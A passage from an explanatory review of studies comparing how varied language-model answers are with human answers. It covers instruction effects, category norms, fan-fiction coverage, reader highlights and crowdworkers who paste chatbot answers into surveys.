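| Any positive number | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% |

The year question shows the largest change. Two people would name the same year at most 6% of the time when choosing freely, judging by the most common answers, and at least 39% of the time when trying to match.

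Asking people to match each other's answers can also change which answer is most common. Roses were already the most popular flower and became more so, but red overtook blue as the most common colour, and 1 overtook 7 as the most common number. A researcher therefore can't work out what people would say under one instruction by widening or narrowing the spread of their answers under another.

### Avoiding a stranger

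Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, added the opposite goal and also gave the task to language models. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of three groups, which all answered the same 12 questions. The "pick" group only had to give valid answers, the "match" group tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner, and the "avoid" group tried to give a different one. Sixteen models answered each question 50 times under each instruction.

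The researchers measured the *agreement rate*, which is the collision probability with each answer's match to itself left out. The table shows the most common answer to four of the questions, with the 16 models pooled:

| Question | Source | Pick | Match | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | People | Paris, 14.4% | New York, 50.0% | Oslo, 3.3% |
| City | Models | Tokyo, 44.7% | Paris, 53.3% | Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar, 16.6% each |
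| Flower | People | rose, 48.6% | rose, 84.0% | rose, 9.5% |
| Flower | Models | rose, 70.9% | rose, 93.5% | sunflower, 10.4% |
| Letter | People | A, 41.9% | A, 73.0% | A, 7.3% |
| Letter | Models | A, 27.3% | E, 50.1% | Q, 32.7% |
| Month | People | April, 12.4% | November, 36.0% | February, 16.7% |
| Month | Models | January, 22.8% | January, 51.0% | September, 29.8% |

On average, two answers from the same model matched 58% of the time under "pick", 72% under "match" and 27% under "avoid". Under every instruction, each of the 16 models matched itself more often than people matched each other, although for one small DeepSeek model the difference under "match" could be due to chance.

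Comparing people and models under different instructions can reverse that result. Four of the models had agreement rates of 11% or 12% under "avoid", lower than the 14% for people who simply picked an answer. Researchers who asked people for any city and a model for an unusual one could therefore conclude that the model's answers were more varied.

The experiment is also the closest evidence here on paying people for originality, since members of the "avoid" group could earn a $1 bonus if they and their partner differed on one randomly chosen question. The stated goal probably changed their answers more than the money did. Two ordinary answers already differ 86% of the time, so extra effort raised the expected bonus by only about ten cents. But no group had the goal without the bonus, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

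NoveltyBench's respondents had no bonus or partner, but knowing the benchmark's purpose may have worked partly like an instruction to differ.

### Creativity, quantity and later answers

Creativity tests often ask for both quantity and originality. Dolan says that Wenger and Kenett's alternative uses task called for as many creative uses as possible. Someone who focuses on "as many" will write down every use that comes to mind, including the obvious ones that someone focusing on "creative" would leave out. Psychologists have generally found that when people are told to be creative, their ideas are more original but they produce fewer of them. If people and models weigh the two goals differently, part of the gap between their answers will come from the instruction.

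The number of answers each person gives matters because people's later ideas tend to be more unusual than their first ones. Psychologists call this the *serial-order effect*. A sample of first answers will therefore usually be narrower than one that also includes later answers.

The effect could have widened the gap in Azad and Baten's comparison, which drew human object uses and slogans at random from people's lists but asked the models for one at a time. Suppose that people's first answers match 20% of the time and all other pairs match 5% of the time (both figures are invented). If everyone lists four ideas, both randomly drawn answers will be first answers only once in 16 pairs:

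1/16 × 20% + 15/16 × 5% = 5.9%

The human collision probability would be 5.9% instead of 20%, with the same people and ideas. This can't explain all of Azad and Baten's results, because the models also fell well short of people on stories, where each author had written only one. But it could have inflated the gap on the other two tasks. Asking a group of people for a single use would have shown whether it did.

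### Time and length limits

A tight time limit probably makes people's answers more alike, though in different ways for lists and single answers. People writing a list stop before reaching their more unusual ideas, while people giving a single answer have less time to reject the first thing that comes to mind.

Ballestero and colleagues set no time limit, but the times they recorded fit this. The "avoid" group took an average of 4.9 minutes, compared with 3.9 for the "pick" group and 3.8 for the "match" group. Avoiding other people's answers seems to take more thought than matching them, so a strict time limit could weaken an instruction to differ. However, the times include reading the instructions, which also differed between groups.

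For a model, the nearest equivalent to a time limit is how much reasoning text it generates before answering. *Reasoning models*, which generate a lot of it, had lower agreement rates than the other models under both "pick" and "avoid". A study that gives people three minutes should therefore at least report whether the model could reason first and how much text it was allowed.

Length limits could reduce the measured spread by cutting distinguishing details, or increase it by cutting stock phrases. Length can also affect creativity scores. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, an experiment with people who worked in pairs or with GPT-4o, attributes the model's apparent creative advantage mainly to its longer answers. Giving people and models the same limit is sensible, but researchers still need to report the actual lengths, because models may use all the space while people stop after a sentence.

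### Examples shown beforehand

Examples can lead people to reuse the ideas or features they have just seen, which psychologists call *fixation*, but examples can also help. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), people thought of uses for objects with another person or an AI system, and those who had seen highly creative ideas did better afterwards. The paper suggests "seeding" people with such ideas to improve their performance.

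Better ideas don't guarantee a more varied group, and much depends on whether everyone sees the same example. Suppose that people would normally choose evenly among 20 uses for a brick, giving a collision probability of 0.05. A researcher then shows everyone a new, clever use, and 30% of them adopt it. The collision probability becomes

0.3² + 0.7² × 0.05 = 0.115

The effective number of uses falls from 20 to 8.7, even if the average idea is more original. If each person saw a different example instead of the same one, the same rate of borrowing could leave the group's answers as varied as before, or more varied.

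Examples in a prompt influence people's answers and therefore affect the human baseline. Models may borrow from examples more or less than people do, so leaving examples out is safer. If respondents need an example to understand the task, the researcher can rotate several and give people and models the same set.

### Answering with a partner

In most baselines, people answer alone. A partner adds a second source of ideas but also exposes each person to examples while they are still thinking.

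*Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o, using 208 participants in total. Partners alternated who responded first as they thought of uses for objects and wrote short stories. People's own answers were less creative when they worked with GPT-4o than when they worked with another person. Working with GPT-4o didn't make ideas more original or more diverse than working with a person, and human pairs became more effective over time.

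Similarly, PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that, among 202 university students in Germany, those working in pairs had more original ideas than those working with ChatGPT or a web search. The tasks included finding uses for pants and a fork and imagining a world without food.

Both experiments show that the choice of partner matters, but neither had people work alone, so they don't measure the effect of having a partner at all. The benefit may also depend on how people share the work. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test*, people who said they had left more of the thinking to their partner were less original, but only when the partner was human.

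Partners' answers aren't independent either. If one person suggests using a brick as a doorstop, the other may build on the idea or deliberately avoid it. Treating 68 pairs as 136 separate respondents would make the sample seem larger than it is, and could understate or overstate the spread among people who answer alone. Researchers who use such data as a baseline should sample pairs, then draw one answer from each.

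### Asking a model for several answers with probabilities

The number of answers requested also has a large effect on models. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes replacing "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. In its main illustration, five runs of the ordinary prompt all produced a pun about coffee getting mugged, while a single run of the new prompt produced five different jokes.

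The paper's explanation starts with typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar answers. It treats the reward r that a model receives for an answer y to a prompt x as a mixture of real quality and typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε

Here π_ref(y | x) is the answer's probability under the base model, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Preference training typically increases the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

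π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. For example, if a base model chooses a river metaphor 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%, a γ of 3 changes those shares to 78%, 17% and 5% and raises the collision probability from 0.38 to 0.64.

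To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to answers that were more probable under a base model. The estimated strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this preference may reflect real differences in quality.

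On this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one. If it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied list, which can approximate the base model's distribution. In creative writing, asking for several responses with probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of the ordinary prompt and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

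The comparison held the total number of answers equal, but several answers from one run aren't independent samples. Even a model that gave every user the same five jokes would have a collision probability of 0.20 in the pooled answers, compared with 1 for a model that always told the same joke. The 1.6 to 2.1 range also combines the effects of asking for several answers and asking for probabilities. For a matching human baseline, researchers would ask each person for five jokes and report the overlap between lists separately from the variety within them.

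Ballestero and colleagues tested a related approach that ended each run with a single answer. They asked the models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or every possible answer for months and letters, and then choose one at random. Two choices by the same model matched 12% of the time, compared with 27% under "avoid" and 58% under "pick". Choices by two different models matched 4% of the time. The models could produce plenty of valid answers but didn't choose among them evenly, since truly random choices from such lists would match only about 2% of the time.

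### When the same words mean different things

People and models may interpret the same instruction as different tasks. A person asked to name any city may choose one they know or like. Chicago and Houston were among the five most common answers in the "pick" group, although neither is an obvious example of a typical city worldwide. A model trained to be helpful may instead interpret the request as asking for a standard example. In one printed reasoning excerpt, a model considered a more unusual character trait but chose bravery after deciding to "probably stick with a common one to be safe".

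That is only one example, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. A clearer instruction is a better test. If the whole gap came from models assuming that the researcher wanted a typical answer, it should disappear when the prompt tells them to avoid matching other answers. It didn't disappear. Under "avoid", models still matched themselves 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Their reasoning usually described looking for an obscure answer, so most seem to have understood the goal. But the same model often repeated the same obscure answer, and different models favoured some of the same ones, such as Q and Ulaanbaatar.

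People can also use information that isn't in the prompt. In the "match" group, 36% chose November, probably because they took part on 24 November and expected their partners to notice the date too. The models favoured January. Adding the date to the models' prompt would make its wording less like what people saw, but it would give the models information that people already had.

The models' prompts differed in another way. The "match" and "avoid" versions told the models to think thoroughly, while the "pick" version didn't. The researchers attribute the changes to the goal, but some could come from the extra reasoning. Here are the agreement rates for four of the models:

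| Source | Pick | Match | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Separate runs of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same answer less often when the model was instructed to match than when it wasn't. It produced visible reasoning under "match" but not under "pick", which may have led different runs to different answers. Gemma's answers hardly changed with the instructions. Averaging across models hides these differences, and developers have since released newer versions.

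Other changes to the prompt had less effect on average. Telling the models that the other player was a person, or an identical copy of the model, changed agreement by two percentage points or less, which could be due to chance. Personas based on the human participants brought the models closer to people but left a large gap under "avoid".

### Testing two or three instructions together

Researchers can measure how much the gap between people and models depends on the instructions by giving both the same two or three instructions. These might be a plain request, a request for the first answer that comes to mind, and a request for an answer that few others would give. The main result is then the *interaction*, the difference between how much an instruction changes people's answers and how much it changes models' answers.

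The average agreement rates from Ballestero and colleagues show how to calculate it:

| Instruction | People | Models | Difference | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| Match | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| Avoid | 0.035 | 0.27 | 0.235 | 7.7 |

For "pick" and "avoid", the interaction is

(0.27 − 0.58) − (0.035 − 0.14) = −0.205

The instruction to avoid others' answers changed the models' agreement rate more in percentage points, but people's more in proportion to its starting level. The models' rate fell by 31 points, to a little under half its earlier level, while people's fell by 10.5 points, to a quarter of its earlier level. People's rate started at 14%, so it couldn't have fallen by 31 points. Azad and Baten's human-relative ratio, which rose from 0.49 to 0.76, gives the more favourable view of the models. Researchers should therefore publish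 the agreement rate for every combination of instruction and source, so that readers can calculate the interaction either way.

The procedure needs a few precautions:

- Assign each person to one instruction at random, because someone who has just tried to be unusual may continue to do so.
- Start a new conversation for every model answer, and ask people and models for the same number of answers.
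- Keep everything except the goal the same across instructions, including any request to think carefully.
- Ask some respondents afterwards what kind of answer they thought the researcher wanted.
- Resample people, model answers and prompts together to get a margin of error for the interaction itself.

An experiment like this can be cheap. Participants in Ballestero and colleagues' study usually finished in about four minutes and earned $1 plus a possible $1 bonus, so payments to all 301 came to at most $602.

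## Human answers collected for other purposes

Researchers often compare models with existing human answers instead of collecting new ones. Paying 300 people for one-word answers may cost a few hundred dollars, but paying thousands of people to write stories costs far more, and websites already hold huge numbers of stories. Many of these collections are also older than chatbots, so models can't have written them. However, people wrote these answers for their own reasons, such as taking part in a memory study, replying to a stranger's post or entertaining other fans. Those reasons can make the answers more or less varied than replies to the model's prompt would be.

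### Category norms and the One-Word Census

Category norms are tables of how often people name each member of a category. Psychologists mostly use them to choose words for experiments. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), who compiled a Canadian set, mention studies of false memories, cued recall and priming (where one word speeds up the response to a related word). Battig and Montague published the best-known American norms in 1969, and Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky updated them in 2004.

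Parikh used the 2004 update as the human baseline for the One-Word Census. The October 2026 version of the census sent 96 prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each. Ninety-five of the prompts ask for a member of a category, and one asks for any word. All of them tell the model to reply with one word, so exact matching is enough to group the answers once plurals and spelling variants are merged.

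In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. The Sahara accounted for 99% of the deserts and quartz for 98% of the minerals. At the other extreme, the most common virtue, honesty, accounted for only 23%. When the prompt allowed any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Among the 87 models from major developers, a single answer passed 80% in 31 categories, so small models aren't responsible for this concentration.

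Parikh used word-frequency data to test whether models repeat an answer because it is the most common word in text. If the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency, their top answer would have averaged a 12% share instead of 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it was only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

The human norms cover 20 of the categories. In 18 of them, the models' most common answer had a larger share than people's most common answer. The two exceptions are "occupation", where "doctor" made up 33% of people's answers and 32% of the models', and "country", where most of the American students named their own.

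| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 36% | 69% |
| Average number of answers with a share above 5%, 20 categories | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Share of the most common answer, one vote per model, 14 categories | 34% | 75% |
| Effective number of answers, one vote per model, 14 categories | 8.9 | 2.2 |

The last two rows count only each model's most frequent answer, because each student also gave one answer. This makes the models look somewhat too uniform, because it removes their randomness, while a student's single answer still depends on what came to mind that day. Drawing one of each model's eight answers at random would be a closer match. On average, it would give the same shares as pooling all eight, as the first two rows do.

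The models rarely gave answers that people wouldn't. In the one-vote comparison, 92% of their votes went to answers that at least one student had named. They mostly left out the students' second most common answers. Orange, for example, made up 14% of the students' first answers for a fruit but only 3 of the models' 828 answers (0.4%).

### First answers and single answers

Norms contain several figures for each item, and not all of them suit this comparison. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, distinguishes *dominance*, the share of participants who list an item anywhere, from *first occurrence*, the share who list it first. Suppose 100 people all write "oak, pine, maple" in that order. Counting every mention gives three equally common trees, while counting first answers gives only oak. Parikh used first answers, so people don't look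 more varied just because they wrote lists.

Giving a first answer is still not the same task as giving only one. The students were listing as many items as they could in a limited time, so they had no reason to think about which one to put first. That may have made their first answers more alike than those of people who could choose one item at leisure. But some people asked for only one answer may choose a standard example to be safe. We can't tell from the norms which effect is larger. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the norms, though, because Ballestero and colleagues asked both people and models for a single answer and also found that the models repeated themselves much more.

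The wording of the category matters too. In six of the 20 categories, the norms used a different phrase from the census, so Parikh sent the norms' exact wording to 44 of the models. The change turned one of the models' most varied categories into one of their most uniform. Diamond had made up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone", with sapphire at 27%, but it made up 88% for "a precious stone".

Parikh also checked whether the one-word limit causes the repetition. He sent the prompts again without it and recorded the first answer in each reply:

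| Most common answer | Share with the limit | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 94% | 95% |
| rose | 93% | 85% |
| apple | 83% | 84% |
| blue | 81% | 77% |

The one-word limit doesn't make the models' answers converge, although it can change which answer is most common when the answers are people's names. When asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly answered Picasso. Without the limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. But this test doesn't make the models' task the same as the students'. To match them, Parikh would have to ask the models for long lists and keep the first item of each, or ask people for one word.

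The students also had limited time to think, whereas some models can generate reasoning before they answer. Parikh tested 25 of these models with reasoning on and off. With it off, 22 of the 25 gave less conventional answers. On average, their answers were about a third less likely to occur among the other models' answers. Direct replies are arguably the closer match to the students' timed answers, so part of the gap may come from the models' default settings. Ballestero and colleagues found less repetition among reasoning models, but they compared different models with one another, whereas Parikh compared each model with itself. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can agree more with other models without repeating itself more.

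The size of the gap holds mainly for categories like those in the norms. The models' top answer averaged 69% in the 20 shared categories, compared with a median of 58% across all 96, so the shared categories are more likely to have an obvious favourite. The students were American undergraduates from around 2004, and Parikh expects a broader group would have given more varied answers.

### Replies on X

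Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, took their human answers from the social network X. They asked for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, and told people not to use language models or search engines. They kept the first ten replies to each question. Each of eight models answered each question ten times, which also gave about 30 items per question. Six of the models allowed the researchers to set the temperature:

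| Question | Different items, people on X | Six models at temperature 0.3 | Six models at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential people | 25 of 28 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Television series | 25 of 30 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Cities | 27 of 30 | 5.2 | 9.8 |

The model figures are averages per model, out of about 30 items. Each answer should contain three different items, so the lowest possible score is 3, and the models came close to it at the low temperature. The low temperature explains much of the gap, because the number of different items roughly doubled at temperature 1. Even when also instructed to answer from diverse perspectives, the models averaged only 13.3 people and 13.6 cities. All the models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

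Replies on X normally appear below the post, so people who answered later could probably read the earlier answers. Shur-Ofry and colleagues don't report whether respondents read them. Someone who sees Paris in three replies has a reason to suggest Lisbon instead. A model can also avoid repeating its earlier answers when they are in its context, but they weren't if each run started afresh. Respondents may also have wanted to seem interesting to an audience.

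The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. People who tried to avoid a stranger's answer matched each other about a quarter as often as people who answered freely. Only three of the 30 cities named on X repeated an earlier one. If the respondents were avoiding repeats that strongly, independent respondents might have produced about 12 repeats, leaving 18 different cities instead of 27. Eighteen is still well above the models' 9.8, but the gap would be about half as wide.

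Some evidence suggests that people weren't avoiding every repeat. The researchers also looked at ten later replies across the three threads, and nine of the 30 items in them had already appeared in the first ten replies. A mixture of people who read the thread and people who didn't would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't settle the question.

Wrong answers can also add to the human variety. For example, the later replies about the nineteenth century include Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928. The respondents were also not representative of the public, since all three threads come from one account, apparently that of the co-author Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist. The study is decent evidence that the models of the time gave narrow answers, but ten replies on a public thread are a poor baseline for measuring how narrow those answers were.

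### Stories from r/WritingPrompts

The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts looks like a much better match for a model's task, because one prompt can have many human answers. D K and Hatzel took their human stories from it, as did Azad and Baten.

Writers choose which prompts to answer, whereas a researcher sends every prompt to every model. Writers with nothing unusual to say about a prompt can skip it, so the stories may be more varied than if everyone had to write one. They could instead be less varied if a prompt mainly attracts fans of one genre.

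Writers can also see earlier stories. If someone has already used the obvious twist, later writers have a reason to look for another, though they may also imitate a popular story. D K and Hatzel reduced this influence by allowing at most 15 minutes between paired stories. Researchers who collect the stories with the most votes get a sample of what readers liked rather than of what people wrote.

The forum is also public and many of its stories are years old, so they are probably in the training data of many models. A model that has memorised one popular story for a prompt could repeat it on every run, while a model that has seen twenty stories for the same prompt could appear more varied than it would on a new prompt. Researchers can limit this by writing new prompts, but then they need new human stories too.

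### Harry Potter fan fiction

Even a varied set of model stories may leave out much of what people write. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this with stories from Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction website. They selected 4,000 Harry Potter texts of 200 to 250 words and repeatedly split them at random into halves. They used one half as the reference and the other to measure how well a fresh sample of human texts would cover it. Five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each generated 2,000 stories at each of two temperatures.

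The researchers embedded all the texts and measured the distances between them. A reference text counts as covered if at least one model story lies within a fixed distance ε of it:

coverage = |{h ∈ H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

Here H is the set of reference texts, M is the set of model stories and d(h, M) is the distance from text h to the nearest model story. To set ε, the researchers found the distance from each reference text to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference set and took the median. (This is a different quantity from Good–Turing coverage.)

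In their illustration, people suggest these uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". If a model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash, it covers the first three human answers but misses the belt, so coverage is 3/4. The lash adds to the model's variety but doesn't raise coverage, because it matches no human answer.

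The study applied the same method to real answers about ropes and to lists of ten unrelated words:

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by other people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.40 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.43 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.53 |

The model column averages all five models and both temperatures. For fan fiction, the best single result was 0.553, from the smallest model at the higher temperature. The ratio depends on how close two texts must be to count as a match. For fan fiction, it fell to 0.36 with a stricter distance and rose to 0.70 with a looser one. People covered more than the models at every distance tested, so the finding that people cover more is more reliable than the claim that models reach about half of what people write.

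Yang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the fan-fiction result. The models all answered one prompt, "Write a Harry Potter fanfiction story in 200 to 250 words". The human writers had no common prompt and decided for themselves what to write, for readers who already knew the books. Two thousand texts with different starting points should vary more than the same number of replies to one prompt, whether people or models write them.

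This could explain some of what the models missed. For the best-performing model, 89% of the covered passages named a Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of the uncovered ones. A model that has to write a Harry Potter story in 250 words will naturally mention Harry or Hogwarts, while an author who posts under a Harry Potter heading can leave the names out because readers have already chosen the subject. The uncovered passages also contained more sentence fragments, which might reflect how people write on the website as much as a wider imagination.

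The human figure of 0.885 may also be somewhat high. The researchers had no author records for these texts, so stories by one person could fall into both halves and cover each other. The objection about prompts applies less to the rope and word tasks, where people and models did similar things, and the gap was wider there. These models therefore probably cover less of the human range than a fresh group of people would, but the study can't show how much of the fan-fiction gap would remain if people had answered the same request.

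### Passages that readers highlighted

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, argue that giving crowdworkers the same guidelines makes their answers more alike. They therefore used passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes on Glasp, a website for saving and sharing highlights. The data consist of 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web documents. One of the two researchers runs Glasp.

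Eighteen models ranked the sentences of each document by importance, and the top fifth counted as the model's choice. Readers and models both select from the same list of sentences, so this comparison needs no rule for grouping answers. It does need a null comparison, since two readers who both highlight sentences near the top of a page will agree to some extent by position alone. If A and B are two selections of b sentences each, the measure is

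excess agreement = (|A ∩ B| − E|A′ ∩ B′|) / b

A ∩ B is the set of sentences in both selections. A′ and B′ are random replacements of similar length and position in the document, and E is the average over many replacements.

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection contains 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 of these, and position and length explain all but 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7, and position and length leave 2.8 unexplained. Their excess agreement was 0.203, about five times the readers' 0.040. This pair is unusually similar, though. The median excess agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, and 28 pairs agreed less than two readers did.

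Part of the difference comes from how the researchers shortened the selections. A model's selection contains its highest-ranked sentences. A reader who has highlighted 21 sentences hasn't ranked them, so the researchers keep 14 at random and may discard the most important ones. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe shortened GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's selections at random too, the two models' agreement fell by 40%, to 0.122, and the gap with readers halved. If the median model pair's agreement also fell by 40%, it would be about 0.056, slightly above the readers' figure.

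The models were also all asked to pick out important sentences, while the readers may have had different goals. One person might highlight a statistic to quote and another a recipe step to remember. The researchers tested the effect of this difference by asking one model to predict what a reader would highlight instead. Its agreement with its original selection fell to 39% of its usual self-agreement, compared with 91% when they only reworded the original request. The drop can't all be attributed to the change of goal, because the model may have made worse selections under the new one, but it suggests that sharing a goal raises agreement considerably.

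Other readers' highlights were less of a problem than the visible replies on X because the website hides highlights by default, though the researchers couldn't check how many people had changed that setting. They also had to exclude most readers for highlighting too few sentences. Their result is good evidence that models given one task agree more than people reading for their own reasons. It is weaker evidence about what people would choose if given the same task, and a claim about the models themselves requires that comparison.

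### Search results

Wright and colleagues compared 27 models with the top 40 Google results on each topic instead of people's answers, and found every model less varied than the search results. GPT-5 was the most varied model, but the gap was still at least 18.7%, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The figure is a minimum because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples.

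The newer models were generally more varied than the older ones, and giving a model search results also increased variety. Parikh found no such increase across releases in the one-word answers, so a model can evidently include more facts in an essay without varying its one-word answers more.

Forty search results can't be treated as forty respondents, because a single encyclopedia page may combine the work of hundreds of people and several news sites may publish the same agency report. The prompts also differed. The models answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, for anything from essays to short explanations, while the search baseline used one set of results per topic, collected in the United States on 1 January 2026. The 18.7% therefore can't be read as a human-relative ratio of about 0.81.

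However, search results are a sensible standard for someone deciding between a chatbot and a search engine, because that person would otherwise have read them. Even then, the figure describes the variety in 40 pages, and someone who opens only the first two results will see much less of it.

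## Crowdworkers who answer with language models

Researchers can pay people to answer the same prompts as the model instead of relying on existing answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues report that they abandoned a three-prompt pilot of this kind because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

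Researchers usually recruit people for these studies through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where *crowdworkers* do small tasks for pay. A crowdworker who pastes in a chatbot's answer normally earns the same fee as one who writes their own. This leads to *contamination*, the presence of model-written answers in a sample presented as human.

### How common the practice is

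The first estimate of how often crowdworkers use language models came about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They took the task from a 2019 study, so they had summaries written before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to tell these from ChatGPT's summaries, then ran it on 46 summaries from their own workers. It labelled 21 (46%) as model-written at the usual threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. Because the sample was small, the margins of error for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

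In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were model-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). These rates may be higher than they would be for a request to name a tree, because summarising a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily.

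Survey questions are closer to the prompts in diversity studies. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The 34% is a share of participants, who may not use a model for every answer. Xu told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a colleague had become suspicious because the answers were longer, had fewer typos and lacked the usual snark.

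More recent studies record what people do while they answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three Prolific studies in which software flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and researchers checked each flagged answer by hand. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged participants who copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a model.

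| Data collected | Platform | Evidence | Estimated model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Classifier, 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Classifier, 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Keystrokes, 928 people | about 9% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Pasting and self-reports, 50 people | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Pasting and self-reports, 49 people | 84% |

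The lower Prolific figures for 2025 don't show that the practice has declined, because the tasks and the methods changed too. The keystroke study also included measures to deter cheating, and the 8% figure represents only four people.

The gap between platforms is too large to be explained by chance in small samples. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants who admitted using a model may have been clicking at random, but about 80% would still be flagged without the self-reports. About 41% of the participants there also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or may have been the same person.

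Researchers often don't know whether their own data contains model-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed model-written answers, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

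### Automated respondents

A crowdworker can also have software complete a whole survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to complete surveys on its own and shows that it could pass standard quality checks. This result does not establish how often crowdworkers use such programs.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues tried to measure how many of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms were AI agents. Their test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older scripted bots. The study also found signs that people used models to improve their answers, especially to open-ended or difficult questions.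 A rate below 1% for automated respondents therefore doesn't contradict the 8% and 9% rates for people who paste.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, and that two Prolific employees were among the authors. Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders can't test the tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and all 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but it can't show how the tool would handle a program designed to evade it. In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. Gordon also co-wrote that reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

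For human baselines collected outside Mechanical Turk, the larger known problem is real people pasting in a chatbot's answers.

### How contamination changes the measured spread

Suppose that a share c of the answers in a "human" sample is model-written. The earlier formula for a pool of two communities then gives the observed collision probability, with chatbot users as the second community:

κ(observed) = (1 − c)²κ(H) + 2c(1 − c)κ(HM) + c²κ(M)

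Here κ(H) is the chance that two human answers match, κ(M) is the chance that two model-written answers match, and κ(HM) is the chance that a human answer matches a model-written one. The three weights are the shares of answer pairs that are both human, mixed, and both model-written. The model-written answers may come from several chatbots, so κ(M) may differ from the collision probability of the model under study.

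Suppose that κ(H) is 0.05, κ(HM) is 0.10, κ(M) is 0.50 and 40% of the answers are model-written:

0.36 × 0.05 + 0.48 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.146

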